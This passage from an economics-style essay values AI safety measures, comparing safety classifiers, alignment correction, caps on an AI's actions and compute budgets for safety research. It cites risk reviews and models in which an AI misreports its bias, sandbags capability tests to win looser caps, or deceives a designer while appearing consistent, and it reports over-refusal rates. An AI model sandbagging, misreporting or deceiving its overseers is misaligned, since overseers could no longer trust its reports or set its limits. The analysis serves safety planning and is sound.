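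The rate of refusals and the computation required have both fallen since then. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), by Anthropic researchers, describes a system in which one classifier checks every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a second classifier that uses more computation. The system refused 0.05% of ordinary requests and used a fortieth of the computation of the single-stage classifier that the researchers started from. A buyer who relied on the 2025 figures would now overstate the cost of this kind of restriction.

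An average over all requests can still understate the loss to particular users. In a hypothetical case where 1% of requests concern biology and all the mistaken refusals fall on them, an overall rate of 0.05% means that biologists lose 5% of their requests. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes a problem of this kind in a reply to a critic, reprinted in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. He writes that, even after months of work on the classifiers, catching nearly all dangerous biology requests means flagging a significant number of harmless ones. He adds that competitors sometimes win customers by advertising more permissive models. He was defending the company's record and gives no figure for the lost business.

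When a classifier wrongly flags a request to Claude Fable 5, a weaker model answers it, so the user loses less value than if the request were refused. If the classifiers wrongly flag 1% of requests and the weaker model's answers are worth 80% as much, users lose 0.2% of the value of the service instead of 1%. For a task that only the stronger model can do, the user loses as much as they would from a refusal.

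Delaying a release until a restriction is ready can cost more than running the restriction. Amodei writes that Anthropic had models of this class in February 2026 but did not make one generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against hacking. Until then, only selected partners could use them, for cyberdefence. Amodei says Anthropic probably gave up a significant part of a several-month lead. In the worked example, if the firm had to hold back its model until the filter was ready and each month of delay cost $3 million, a three-month delay would cancel out the restriction's entire net benefit.

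A test of a restriction therefore has to measure both how often the model complies with harmful requests and how often it rejects harmless ones. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports that Anthropic advises developers to do this. A model that refused every question about suicide would get a perfect refusal score, but it would fail the people who most need help.

The measured effect of a restriction may also fail to carry over to deployment, because a classifier can only block what it screens. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the company document of the same name, notes that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers and revised its assessment of chemical and biological risk as a result. If a gap left a tenth of dangerous requests unscreened, a classifier that blocks 95% of what it screens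 would block only about 86% of all dangerous requests. The share getting through would nearly triple, from 5% to 14.5%, with no change in the classifier's test score.

### Why safeguards may deserve little of the credit

A developer can't skip the chain and judge its safeguards by how low the risk turns out to be, because a low risk can have several causes. For example, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. The argument rests on separate claims about what the models can do covertly, whether they are misaligned, and whether safeguards would stop the harm if they were.

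In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this case for METR, an organization that evaluates frontier AI models. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of alignment training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal report, so it is an informed judgement rather than a measurement of how much each factor contributed.

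Suppose, for example, that there is a 2% chance that a model is capable of causing a catastrophe, a 10% chance that it is misaligned, and a 50% chance that safeguards fail to stop it. If these are independent, the risk of catastrophe is 0.1%, and a correction that halves the chance of misalignment removes 0.05 percentage points. If the next model has a 50% chance of being capable enough, the same correction would remove 1.25 points. At the same price per point, it would be worth 25 times as much, even if its test result were identical.

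So a low value today is a poor reason to dismiss a correction that developers will still be using in a few years. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) gives some reason to expect change. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of July 2026 was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that automates AI research. For an intervention that lasts several years, a buyer should forecast H for each year instead of multiplying the current figure by T.

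### When the order reverses, and what a test is worth

Carry-over is the least reliable factor in the worked example's estimate for the correction. The net benefits below come from varying only that factor.

| Carry-over of the correction | Correction | Restriction |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | $21 million | $9 million |
| 60% | $12 million | $9 million |
| 50% | $9 million | $9 million |
| 30% | $3 million | $9 million |
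| 20% | zero | $9 million |

The order reverses at 50%, not far below the assumed 60%. The firm could not determine from the measured results for *Alignment Pretraining* whether it is above or below 50%.

Suppose the firm thinks carry-over is equally likely to be 90% or 30%. The average is 60%, so without more information it picks the correction and expects a net benefit of $12 million. If a test could first reveal the true rate, the firm would pick the correction if carry-over were 90%, for a net benefit of $21 million, and the restriction if it were 30%, for $9 million. The average of these is $15 million, so the test is worth up to $3 million to the firm, even if it prevents no harm itself. Economists call this the value of information, meaning the expected gain from choosing after learning something instead of before.

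If ten firms faced the same choice, the answer would be worth $30 million to them together, but no single firm would pay more than $3 million for it.

Information is worth nothing if it can't change the decision. If the firm were unsure whether the restriction's carry-over was 70% or 90%, the restriction's net benefit would be either $6.75 million or $11.25 million. Both are below the correction's expected $12 million, so the firm would have no reason to pay to find out which was right. The test of the correction would also be worth nothing if the firm had time for both interventions. Even at 30% carry-over, the correction is worth more than it costs, so the firm would buy both whatever the result.

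Real tests also make mistakes. If the test gives the right answer 80% of the time, a bad result lowers the correction's expected net benefit to $6.6 million, which is low enough that the firm would still switch to the restriction. But the test is worth only $1.2 million. If it is right no more than two thirds of the time, the correction is at least as good a choice as the restriction even after a bad result, so the test is worth nothing. This standard is hard for current alignment evaluations to meet. Jurkovic and colleagues were not confident that the methods in Anthropic's report would detect a higher risk if there were one, and a buyer has little reason to change its decision based on a test that is likely to give a reassuring result either way.

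## Correction and restriction valued in the same model

The firm in the earlier examples could buy a correction or a restriction but not both. Most developers can do both, so the value of each depends on whether the developer also has the other. Two interventions are substitutes if having one lowers the value of the other, and complements if having one raises that value. Separate estimates can't show which they are, because that depends on how much the mistakes they prevent overlap.

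The model by Bergemann and colleagues measures training and caps on an AI's actions by the same loss, so the two can be compared directly. The model is purely theoretical, and the paper calls its examples deliberately stylized.

### The best cap for a known bias

The AI picks an action a, which is a number. The best action for the human equals a state θ, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. For example, θ could be the dose of a drug that a patient needs. The AI observes θ perfectly and the human doesn't. The human's loss is the squared error, (a − θ)², but the AI prefers the action θ + b, where b is its bias. Without intervention, the AI overshoots by b every time, so the human's loss is b².

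The human can impose a cap c, such as a spending limit or a limit on what the AI may authorize, but has to set it before the state is known. The AI then takes θ + b if the cap allows it and c otherwise. The cap matters only when θ is above c − b. In those cases the error starts at +b and falls as θ rises, until at θ = 1 the AI undershoots by 1 − c. Averaging the squared errors over all states gives

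L(c) = (c − b)b² + [b³ + (1 − c)³]/3.

The first term covers the states in which the AI is free, and the second covers the states in which the cap binds. Raising the cap slightly changes the loss at the rate b² − (1 − c)², which is zero when

c = 1 − b.

At that point the errors under the cap run evenly from +b to −b, so overshooting and undershooting balance. Putting this cap back into the formula gives the lowest loss the human can reach:

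L = b² − (4/3)b³.

The cap is therefore worth (4/3)b³ for biases up to 0.5. For larger biases, the best cap stays at 0.5, and the AI takes that action in every state because its preferred action is always higher.

With a bias of 0.3, the best cap is 0.7, which lowers the loss from 0.09 to 0.054. The cap binds in 60% of cases, and in half of those the right action is above the cap. Blocking those actions causes 0.009 of the remaining loss, so the 0.036 reduction already accounts for the useful service lost to the cap.

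### Why the separate values don't add up

To turn these losses into money, let an error as wide as the whole range, from 0 to 1, cost $1 billion. An error of 0.3 then costs $90 million, and each 0.001 of loss is worth $1 million. The price is invented. The correction lowers the bias from 0.3 to 0.2, the human is risk-neutral, and the baseline is an AI that is in use without a cap. (If the human could also decline to use the AI, the baseline might be different.)

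| In place | Bias | Cap | Loss | Value compared with baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.3 | none | 0.090 | – |
| Cap alone | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.054 | $36.0 million |
| Correction alone | 0.2 | none | 0.040 | $50.0 million |
| Both | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.029 | $60.7 million |

Correction and the cap are strong substitutes. Separately, they are worth $50 million and $36 million, which add up to $86 million, but having both is worth only $60.7 million. The $25.3 million difference is the value of reducing errors that either intervention would have reduced on its own. Correction adds only $24.7 million once the cap is in place, and the cap adds only $10.7 million once correction is in place.

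Multiplying percentages doesn't work either, because it overstates what the pair is worth. Correction alone removes 56% of the loss and the cap alone removes 40%. If the cap still removed 40% of the loss left after correction, the pair would be worth $66 million. But the share the cap removes is (4/3)b, which falls from 40% to 27% when correction reduces the bias b from 0.3 to 0.2. In Shulman and Thornley's example of two measures against engineered pathogens, the second measure halved whatever risk remained. Here, the cap removes a smaller share of the remaining loss when the AI is better behaved.

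The credit each intervention gets depends on which is counted first. If correction is counted first, it gets $50 million and the cap gets $10.7 million; if the cap is counted first, it gets $36 million and correction gets $24.7 million. Averaging over the two orders gives the Shapley value, which is $37.3 million for correction and $23.3 million for the cap. This may be a fair way to divide credit between two teams, but it doesn't help a developer decide what to buy. A developer whose AI already has a cap should compare the cost of correction with the $24.7 million in value it would add.

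Correction is worth $14 million more than the cap, whether each is valued on its own or as an addition to the other. Mixing the two methods can reverse the ranking, for example when someone compares the value of a cap when the developer introduced it ($36 million) with the value a new correction would add today ($24.7 million).

The model doesn't include a cost for correction, so I'll assume that correction costs $30 million and the cap $8 million. Judged separately, both are worth buying, since correction has a net benefit of $20 million and the cap $28 million. A buyer who adds these up expects $48 million from the pair but gets $22.7 million, less than the cap alone would bring. Buying only the cap is best, but the buyer can't tell this from the separate valuations.

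### How large the correction has to be

A weaker correction, which reduces the bias from 0.3 to 0.25, is worth $27.5 million by itself, less than the cap. To be worth more than the cap, the correction has to bring the bias below about 0.232. The model therefore compares a particular correction with the best cap for a particular bias, and doesn't provide a general ranking of training over permissions.

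The value of reducing bias also depends on how biased the AI is to begin with. Lowering the bias from 0.5 to 0.4 is worth $90 million without a cap, but only $8.7 million if the developer sets the best cap both before and after the change. With the best cap, lowering it from 0.7 to 0.5 is worth nothing, because the AI's action is fixed at both levels of bias, and a small reduction is worth most when the bias is around 0.25. So if a developer has confined a badly biased AI to a narrow set of actions, modest improvements in its training will appear to have almost no value, even if they are necessary steps towards an AI that could safely have more freedom.

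These figures also assume that the developer loosens the cap after correcting the AI. If the cap stays at 0.7 when the bias falls to 0.2, correction adds $22.3 million instead of $24.7 million. If training removed the bias completely, the old cap would cost $9 million in blocked actions with no benefit. Bergemann and colleagues acknowledge that their framework is static and that a designer might change the rules after seeing what the AI does. Knowledge Problem, a blog whose author works on electricity markets, similarly contrasts the model's designer, whose beliefs are fixed, with market operators, who can revise their rules.

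### Other losses, including a catastrophe

The size of correction's lead over the cap depends on the choice of squared error. If the loss were the size of the error instead, the best cap would still be 0.7, but correction would save 0.10, the cap 0.09 and the pair 0.14. Correction's lead would shrink from more than a third to about a tenth. Squaring favours correction because it gives extra weight to large errors, and a free AI with a bias of 0.3 makes its largest error every time.

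The model also assumes that correcting the AI's bias does not reduce its ability. If the correction introduced random errors with a typical size of 0.12, they would add 0.0144 to the loss, and correction alone would be worth slightly less than the cap.

A more serious omission is catastrophe. No action in the model is much worse than its neighbours. But we can add a disaster by assuming that any action above 1, which no state ever calls for, causes extra damage D. With a bias of 0.3 and no cap, the AI takes such an action in 30% of cases. With a bias of 0.2 it does so in 20% of cases, and with a cap it never does. The values become

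correction: $50 million + 10% of D

cap: $36 million + 30% of D.

The cap is worth more than correction when D exceeds $70 million. If a disaster costs $1 billion, the cap is worth $336 million and correction $150 million. Both together are worth $360.7 million, so correction still adds only $24.7 million once the cap is in place.

This result relies on the cap always holding. If the cap fails one time in ten, leaving the AI unrestricted, it is worth $302 million and correction adds $37 million. Part of correction's value then comes from backing up the cap. The failure rate of real safeguards would matter a great deal because people look for ways around them. The paper's model does not include that possibility.

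### When nobody knows the bias

Developers can't observe an AI's bias after training, so Bergemann and colleagues describe a training method by the distribution of biases it might produce, with mean b̄ and variance σ². They call a low variance "interpretability" because the human then has a clearer idea of what the AI will do.

The best cap now depends on the average squared bias, m = b̄² + σ²:

c = 1 − √m.

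The loss under that cap is

L = m − (2/3)m^(3/2) − (2/3)E[b³],

where E[b³] is the average of the cubed bias. With no uncertainty, this reduces to the earlier formula. It is valid as long as no possible bias is larger than the cap, that is, as long as b ≤ 1 − √m for every b that might occur. If some bias were larger, the AI would hit the cap in every state and the formula would no longer hold.

If an AI's bias is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.5, the average is 0.3 and the standard deviation σ is 0.2. The best cap, 0.64, reduces the expected loss from 0.13 to 0.057. This makes the cap worth $73 million, about twice the $36 million a cap is worth when the human knows that the bias is 0.3. The gain comes mainly from the possibility that the bias is 0.5, where a cap reduces the loss most. A developer that is unsure how well its training worked therefore has more reason to restrict the AI.

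Asking the AI about its own bias doesn't help. If its report determined which cap it got, the AI would report whatever bias got it the loosest one. The paper proves that setting the same cap whatever the AI's bias does at least as well as any menu of caps that accounts for this misreporting.

Testing the AI's capability sometimes helps. In another of the paper's examples, an AI can hide abilities but can't fake ones it lacks. If more capable AIs are less biased, they should have looser caps, so they have no reason to underperform on the test. The human then does as well as if capability and bias were known. If more capable AIs are more biased, they would underperform to get the looser cap meant for less capable AIs. The test is worth nothing in that case, because a single cap for all AIs would do just as well.

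### Lower bias and lower uncertainty

Training can improve an AI by reducing its average bias or by making its bias more predictable. The paper's main result is that these two improvements are substitutes in setting the cap but complements in value.

The cap depends on the mean bias b̄ and its standard deviation σ only through the sum b̄² + σ². An AI with a known bias of 0.3 should have a cap of 0.7, and so should one whose bias is equally likely to be 0.06 or 0.42. But the expected loss is 0.054 for the first and 0.047 for the second, so we can't tell how good an AI is from how tightly a sensible developer restricts it.

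To see why the improvements are complements in value, take the AI whose bias is 0.1 or 0.5 and improve it in each way.

| Improvement | Value without a cap | Value with the best cap |
|---|---|---|
| Average bias falls from 0.3 to 0.2 | $50.0 million | $13.2 million |
| Uncertainty disappears | $40.0 million | $2.8 million |
| Both | $90.0 million | $27.4 million |

Without a cap, reducing the AI's bias and making it more predictable are together worth exactly the sum of their separate values. With the best cap, each improvement is worth much less, but the two together are worth $11.5 million more than their separate values combined. A less biased AI gets a looser cap, and predictability matters more when the AI has more freedom. Greater predictability also makes it safer to give the AI that freedom. Bergemann and colleagues prove that, under the best cap, the two improvements are worth more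 together than separately for any symmetric spread of biases within the range where their formula holds.

In this example, the improvements complement each other, and the cap is a substitute for each of them. A funder who assesses each grant separately could therefore undervalue the combination of interpretability research and alignment training, and overvalue the combination of alignment training and access controls.

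### When less uncertainty makes things worse

The second row of the table is small, and it can turn negative. Behind the best cap, a small rise in the variance changes the loss at the rate

c − 2b̄.

If the cap is less than twice the average bias, this is negative, so more uncertainty lowers the loss. The cap is always that low when the average bias is above one third.

For example, an AI known to have a bias of 0.4 causes a loss of 0.0747 under its best cap. An AI whose bias is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.5 causes an expected loss of 0.0726, which is $2.1 million better. The cap limits the extra damage if the bias is 0.5, and the human still gets the full benefit if it is 0.3. Without a cap, the AI with the uncertain bias would be $10 million worse than the other.

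This calculation compares two different AIs, one reliably mediocre and one that might be better or worse. Interpretability research usually tries to find out which kind of AI the developer already has, so the calculation doesn't show that research into what AIs want can do harm. If the developer could learn whether the bias was 0.3 or 0.5 before setting the cap, the average loss would be 0.0687, so the knowledge would be worth $3.9 million. A developer that sets its own cap can't lose by learning more, because it can ignore what it learns.

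Bergemann and colleagues give behavioural tests and studies of a model's internals as examples of ways to lower the variance. The formula fits these examples poorly because it holds the average bias fixed, whereas a developer who learns anything about the bias from a test will usually change its estimate of the average too.

### How a cap changes the choice of training method

A restriction can also change which correction a developer should choose. The paper considers training methods indexed by a number κ from 0 to 1. As κ rises, the average bias falls from 0.36 to 0.26, but the standard deviation rises from 0 to 0.26. This might describe training that improves an AI's usual behaviour while making its remaining failures harder to predict.

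A designer who can't restrict the AI picks κ of about 0.53, and one who will impose the best cap picks about 0.82.

| | κ = 0.53 | κ = 0.82 |
|---|---|---|
| Average bias | 0.307 | 0.278 |
| Standard deviation | 0.107 | 0.197 |
| Loss without a cap | $106 million | $116 million |
| Loss with the best cap | $56.5 million | $53.8 million |

The cap prevents most of the damage from a badly biased AI, so the designer can accept more uncertainty in return for a lower average. If the training team chose its method without considering the cap, and another team added the cap later, the AI would cause about $2.6 million more loss than necessary. That is a small part of the total, and it comes from the paper's illustrative curve. But the cap still reverses the ranking of the two methods, so a developer can't always pick the best training method first and decide on restrictions afterwards.

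If the cap failed more than about a fifth of the time, the more predictable method (κ of 0.53) would again be better than the less predictable one (κ of 0.82). Adding the disaster from the earlier variation favors the less predictable method, because the chance of an action above 1 without a cap equals the average bias, which is about 31% with κ of 0.53 and 28% with κ of 0.82. The cap would then have to fail more often before the more predictable method became better. If the disaster cost more than about $360 million, the less predictable method would be better however often the cap failed.

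### When the overseer is biased too

The human in these examples sets the cap without bias. As AIs become more capable, developers may instead rely on a weaker AI to oversee a stronger one, and the overseer may be biased. Bergemann and colleagues compare three powers the overseer might have: to approve the stronger AI's action or replace it with a fixed default, to choose which actions are permitted, or to set rewards that change what the stronger AI prefers to do. Permissions are a form of restriction, and rewards are closer to correction.

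In the paper's example, the overseer has a bias of 0.1 and knows the stronger AI's bias, which is 0.3 with probability p and otherwise zero. These are the human's expected losses at the same price as before.

| Chance that the stronger AI is biased | Approval | Permissions | Rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $4.5 million | $5.7 million | $10 million |
| 50% | $45 million | $33 million | $10 million |

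Rewards cost $10 million in both rows because the overseer uses them to give the stronger AI its own bias of 0.1, whatever the stronger AI was like before. Correction by a biased overseer replaces one bias with another, so it is worthwhile only if the original problem is likely enough. In this example, approval is best when p is below about 9%, permissions are best between 9% and 12%, and rewards are best above 12%.

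The paper also describes a set of rewards that would remove the overseer's influence and eliminate the loss. If the overseer misreported the stronger AI's bias, these rewards would sometimes lead the stronger AI to take an extreme action that the overseer dislikes. The scheme works in the model because an honest overseer never triggers the extreme action. It would be dangerous in a real system, where an honest overseer could trigger that action by mistake.

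### Restricting what an AI knows

A restriction can also limit the information an AI receives. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) considers a designer who must decide which patients to treat. The designer gains 1 for each treated patient who benefits and loses 1 for each who doesn't. In the paper's example, 40% of patients would benefit, but the designer doesn't know which ones. The designer can give the AI one more fact about each patient and ask how that fact relates to the benefit of treatment. The AI is either fully aligned with the designer or fully opposed, and its answer has to be consistent with the known 40%.

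If the fact divides patients into groups of 40% and 60%, an aligned AI might use it to identify exactly those who benefit, for a gain of 0.4 per patient. An opposed AI could claim that nobody in the smaller group benefits and that two thirds of the larger group do. This would also mean that 40% of all patients benefit, so the designer would not notice the lie. The designer would treat the larger group, none of whom benefit, and lose 0.6 per patient.

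The designer can limit this damage by choosing a fact that singles out just under 20% of patients. The AI can't persuade the designer to treat the other 80%, because that would require at least half of them to benefit, which is inconsistent with the known rate. The AI can then add or destroy at most about 0.2 per patient.

Let q be the weight that the designer puts on the worst case, which Fudenberg and Liang say can be read as the probability that the AI is opposed. The expected gain per patient is 0.4 − q with full information and about 0.2 − 0.4q with limited information. At q = 0.4, the gains are 0 and 0.04, so the restriction is worth 0.04. A correction that lowered q to 0.3 would raise the gains to 0.10 with full information and 0.08 with limited information, so the designer would drop the restriction. The correction is therefore worth 0.10 if the restriction is unavailable and 0.06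 if it is available, and after the correction the restriction is worth nothing. The two are substitutes in this model as well, although the restriction works differently from a cap.

In a revised version of *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2026) let the AI itself choose which patients to treat. The designer can fix the share of patients the AI must treat and limit how well the AI's information predicts who benefits. In their example, 4/9 of patients would benefit and the worst case has a weight of 5/8. With unlimited information, no treatment rate gives the designer a value above zero, because every gain in the best case comes with an equal loss in the worst case, which has more weight. But if the designer limits the information so that no patient's estimated chance of benefiting is below 1/3, and has the AI treat 1/6 of patients, the best case is a gain of 1/6 and the worst case is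 a loss of 1/18, for a weighted value of 1/36.

These two restrictions don't overlap the way correction and the cap do. If the AI could choose how many patients to treat and had unlimited information, the weighted value would be about −0.18. Fixing the rate at one sixth adds 0.14, limiting the information adds 0.07, and doing both adds 0.21, which happens to be exactly their sum at these settings. Among these four cases, the AI is worth using only when both restrictions apply.

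The best limits also differ between groups of patients. For a group unlikely to benefit, the designer should let the AI have information that identifies patients who clearly need treatment, while limiting information that identifies those whom treatment would harm. For a group likely to benefit, the designer should do the reverse. A cautious designer should rely on the AI mainly where the odds of success are close to even, because its advice can help most there for a given risk. A single figure for the value of restricting an AI would hide these differences.

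Both versions of *Friend or Foe* make the strong assumption that the facts about the patients are as unfavourable as possible whenever the AI is opposed, and as favourable as possible whenever it is aligned. They also assume that lowering q costs nothing and that the designer can lose at most 1 on each patient, which rules out catastrophe. Fudenberg and Liang leave partly aligned AIs for future work, so their model doesn't cover an AI with a bias of 0.3, which usually does roughly what the human wants, or a correction that makes such an AI slightly better.

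## How a fixed budget changes the ranking

In the comparisons so far, a buyer could fund any measure worth more than it cost. Safety teams and funders usually have a set amount to spend, so money spent on one measure is not available for another. *The Green Book 2026* (2026), published by the UK's finance ministry, HM Treasury, defines value for money as the extent to which a proposal "optimises social value within a constrained budget".

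In the example of the $1 billion accident, correcting a model cost $18 million and was worth $30 million, while restricting it cost $5 million and was worth $15 million, so correction had the larger net benefit. Suppose the firm runs several similar models, each with its own 4% risk of such an accident, and has $18 million for safety. It can correct one model or restrict up to three.

| Models the firm runs | Value of correcting one | Value of restricting as many as possible |
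|---|---|---|
| 1 | $30 million | $15 million |
| 2 | $30 million | $30 million |
| 3 or more | $30 million | $45 million |

With three models, restriction is better because the firm can repeat it, and each dollar spent on it brings $3 of value, compared with $1.67 for correction. Correction is still better if there is one model, because the firm has nothing else to buy with the $13 million that restriction leaves over.

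A fixed budget also settles the earlier question of whether lost service lowers a restriction's value or raises its cost. Only spending from that budget counts as a cost. Lost service reduces the firm's revenue, not the safety team's $18 million, so it lowers the restriction's value. If the firm also charged lost service to the safety team, each restriction would use $10 million of the budget and avoid $20 million of harm. The team could then afford only one, and correction, which avoids $30 million of harm, would be the better purchase. Restriction would still have the higher ratio, but the team could not spend the remaining $8 million.

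### What one more dollar of budget is worth

*Critical Ratios and Efficient Allocation* (Weinstein and Zeckhauser, 1973) illustrates the general rule with an agency that has 70 units of budget and five possible projects.

| Project | Net benefit | Budget used | Net benefit per unit of budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40 | 10 | 4 |
| 3 | 100 | 40 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 60 | 30 | 2 |
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 1 |
| 5 | 30 | 40 | 0.75 |

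The agency starts with the highest ratio and works down until the money runs out. It funds projects 4 and 3, which use 50 units, and spends the remaining 20 on two thirds of project 2, for a total net benefit of 180. One more unit of budget would also go to project 2 and add 2 units of net benefit. That is the shadow price of the budget, meaning the value of relaxing the limit by one unit. (Weinstein and Zeckhauser rank by net benefit instead of value before costs. The order is the same if the budget pays the whole cost, because subtracting the cost lowers every ratio by exactly 1.)

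The shadow price falls as the budget grows. Suppose the firm has ten models and can fund any fraction of a measure. With $18 million, it would put an extra dollar toward a fourth restriction and gain $3 of value. At $50 million every model has a restriction, and the firm can only use more money to replace restrictions with corrections. Each replacement costs another $13 million and adds $15 million of value, so an extra dollar is worth about $1.15. At $180 million the firm has corrected every model, and an extra dollar is worth nothing.

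With the shadow price, the firm can compare correction and restriction at any budget. Call it λ, and charge each measure λ dollars for every dollar it uses. Correction is the better choice for a given model if

30 − 18λ > 15 − 5λ,

which means that λ is below about 1.15. A firm that can raise its budget whenever a measure is worth the cost has a λ of 1. It should compare net benefits, which favour correction. A firm with a λ of 3 should choose restriction. Net benefit and value per dollar therefore give different rankings because they assume different answers to the question of what else the money could buy.

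Health services use the same reasoning without putting a money value on health. Epstein, Chalabi and colleagues (2005), in *Mathematical programming for the optimal allocation of health care resources*, modelled a stylized version of the choices facing the UK's National Health Service. They measured benefits in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), each equal to a year of life in full health. The shadow price was the number of QALYs that another £1 million would buy. It fell in steps as the budget grew and reached zero at £338 million, when every group of patients already had the most effective treatment. The inverse of the shadow price is the cost of the last QALY the budget buys, which is the willingness to pay that the budget implies. Later in this section, the same calculation gives a price for AI risk.

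### Measures that come whole

Weinstein and Zeckhauser assume that the agency can fund two thirds of a project and get two thirds of the benefit. If the agency must fund each project fully or not at all, it can reach a net benefit of only 160, either by funding projects 1, 3 and 4 or by funding projects 2 and 3. The first option leaves out project 2, even though its ratio is twice that of project 1, and the second leaves out project 4, which has the best ratio.

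Many safety measures can't be divided, since half a training run doesn't produce half a correction. *Revisiting the decision rule of cost-effectiveness analysis under certainty and uncertainty* (2003) makes a similar point about health programmes, which can't be completely divisible because they treat individual people. It recommends integer programming, which searches for the best combination of whole programmes.

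This matters more for larger measures. When Epstein and colleagues required everyone with type 1 diabetes to get the same treatment, the health service lost 520 years of healthy life. With the same requirement for a small group of lymphoma patients, it lost only 19 years. A funder that makes many small grants can therefore rank them by value per dollar and lose little, while a lab deciding on one large training run should compare whole packages.

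The simple ranking also assumes that measures don't affect one another. In the earlier example, correction brought $1.67 of value per dollar on its own but only 82 cents once the AI had a cap on its actions. A buyer who ranks measures for the same model should recalculate the ratios after each purchase.

Money may not be the only limit either. Epstein and colleagues point out that a single ratio can't account for more than one constraint, such as separate yearly budgets or a shortage of specialists. If the firm's engineers can build only one filter before release, the firm can't buy the second and third restrictions at any price, and the $18 million is better spent on a correction. When several resources are scarce, each needs its own shadow price.

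HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025* states that the ministry does not allocate funding simply by ranking projects with different objectives by their benefit-cost ratios. It also rejects arbitrary cut-offs and says a ratio below 1 doesn't automatically mean poor value. This caution seems even more appropriate for AI safety, where much of the estimated benefit is a guess.

### Dividing money between two measures

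Some safety spending, such as on researchers or computing time, can be adjusted in small amounts. The first dollars spent on an intervention usually achieve more than later ones, so the best plan is often to fund several interventions at once. The buyer should divide the budget so that marginal value per dollar is equal across everything funded. If another dollar for correction would add $3 of value and another dollar for restriction only $1, moving a dollar from restriction to correction would gain $2, and the buyer should keep moving money until there is no more gain.

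For example, suppose that spending $x million on correction is worth $16√x million, and spending $y million on restriction is worth $12√y million. With $25 million, the best split is $16 million for correction and $9 million for restriction. The total value is $100 million, compared with $80 million if everything goes to correction. Correction produces more of that total, $64 million against $36 million, but the last dollar spent on each brings $2 of value, so the two are equally valuable at the margin. That $2 is the shadow price of the budget. The marginal values differ only if the budget is divided badly or a limit prevents money from moving between the two.

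### Computing power for safety research

Gan applies this reasoning to computing power, which AI companies can't expand at will. In Gan's model, a lab at full speed uses 50% of its computing power for capability research, which makes models more powerful, 5% for safety research, and 45% to serve customers. The model covers an 18-month "takeoff period" that begins when AI can fully automate coding and ends when AI outperforms top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The lab's total computing power doubles every six months.

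The catastrophe is a permanent loss of human control over AI. Its hazard, the chance per month that it happens if it hasn't happened yet, is

(h + k × speed of progress) × e^(−S).

Here h is the hazard from spending another month at the current level of capability, which arises because a model in use has repeated opportunities to cause harm. The hazard from each step up in capability is k, however fast the lab takes the step. S is the stock of safety knowledge, and adding about 0.69 to it halves all later hazard. The total hazard over the whole period is H, and the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). In Gan's main scenario, that chance is 75% at full speed, so H is 1.39.

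A regulator wants to minimize H under two limits. Customers may lose at most 11.5% of the services they would have received during the takeoff period, or about two months' worth, and no level of capability may arrive more than 12 months late. The second limit represents the threat of a rival overtaking the lab. Gan measures services with an index that rises with the square root of customers' computing power, adjusted for model quality. Services over the takeoff period total 31.3 units, so the budget is 3.6 units.

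If the regulator takes computing power only from customers and keeps the shares constant, safety research can grow from 5% to 14.8%, which leaves customers with 35.2%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57.7%. From there, one more percentage point for safety research could come from customers or from capability research.

| Source of the extra point | Hazard removed | Service units lost | Hazard removed per unit lost |
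|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 0.033 | 0.39 | 0.084 |
| Capability research, if freed computing power can serve customers | 0.041 | 0.66 | 0.062 |
| Capability research, if it cannot | 0.041 | 0.37 | 0.111 |

Taking the point from capability research removes 25% more hazard because the lab reaches each new level of capability later, when it has more safety knowledge. The lab also spends longer at each level, which adds danger, but in this scenario the extra knowledge has about five times the effect.

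The service cost depends on how much computing power customers get after the takeoff period, when the lab no longer needs it for capability research. Slowing research by one point delays the end of that period by about 0.11 months. If customers can use all the freed computing power, their share jumps to 95%, so even a short delay is expensive. If they can't use any of it, their share only returns to 45%, and the main cost of delay is a longer wait for better models. Taking computing power for safety from customers is cheaper than taking it from capability research if the customers' share after completion is above Gan's break-even point of 63.5%, and more expensive if it is below.

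The marginal values in the table are unequal, so the regulator would like to move computing power between uses. If customers can't use the freed capacity, the regulator can cut capability research to 40.7% and give customers back their original 45%. This lowers the chance of catastrophe to 54.8% for the same total loss of services. If customers can use it, the regulator would rather take more from them and expand capability research, but Gan's rules don't allow research to exceed 50%. Marginal values only need to be equal across uses that the buyer can both expand and cut.

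At this budget, when safety research gets computing power matters more than where that power comes from. In the best plan Gan found that takes computing power only from customers, safety research starts with more than a third of the total and returns to 5% by the midpoint of capability growth. Early safety knowledge reduces all later hazard, and customers lose less while the lab has fewer chips and weaker models. This plan produces the results mentioned earlier, lowering the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14%. In the main scenario, letting the regulator also cut capability research lowers that chance by less than one more percentage point.

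The deadline, by contrast, does not matter. None of the best plans delays any level of capability by more than 5.5 months unless customers get less computing power after completion than they could use, an assumption Gan rejects as inconsistent. The shadow price of the deadline is therefore zero, meaning a thirteenth month would be worth nothing to this regulator.

A stricter policy could run into it. In August 2026, AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts and scenarios about advanced AI, suggested one in *How to pace the US frontier*. A lab would reserve at least 70% of its computing power for customers and 25% for safety research whose results it publishes, leaving at most 5% for capability research. By Gan's formula, holding capability research at 5% would delay the end of the takeoff period by about 15 months. AI Futures Project's own projections assume that the safety work would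 also advance capability as much as another 5% of computing power would. In that case, the delay would be about 10 months.

### When capability research becomes the cheaper source

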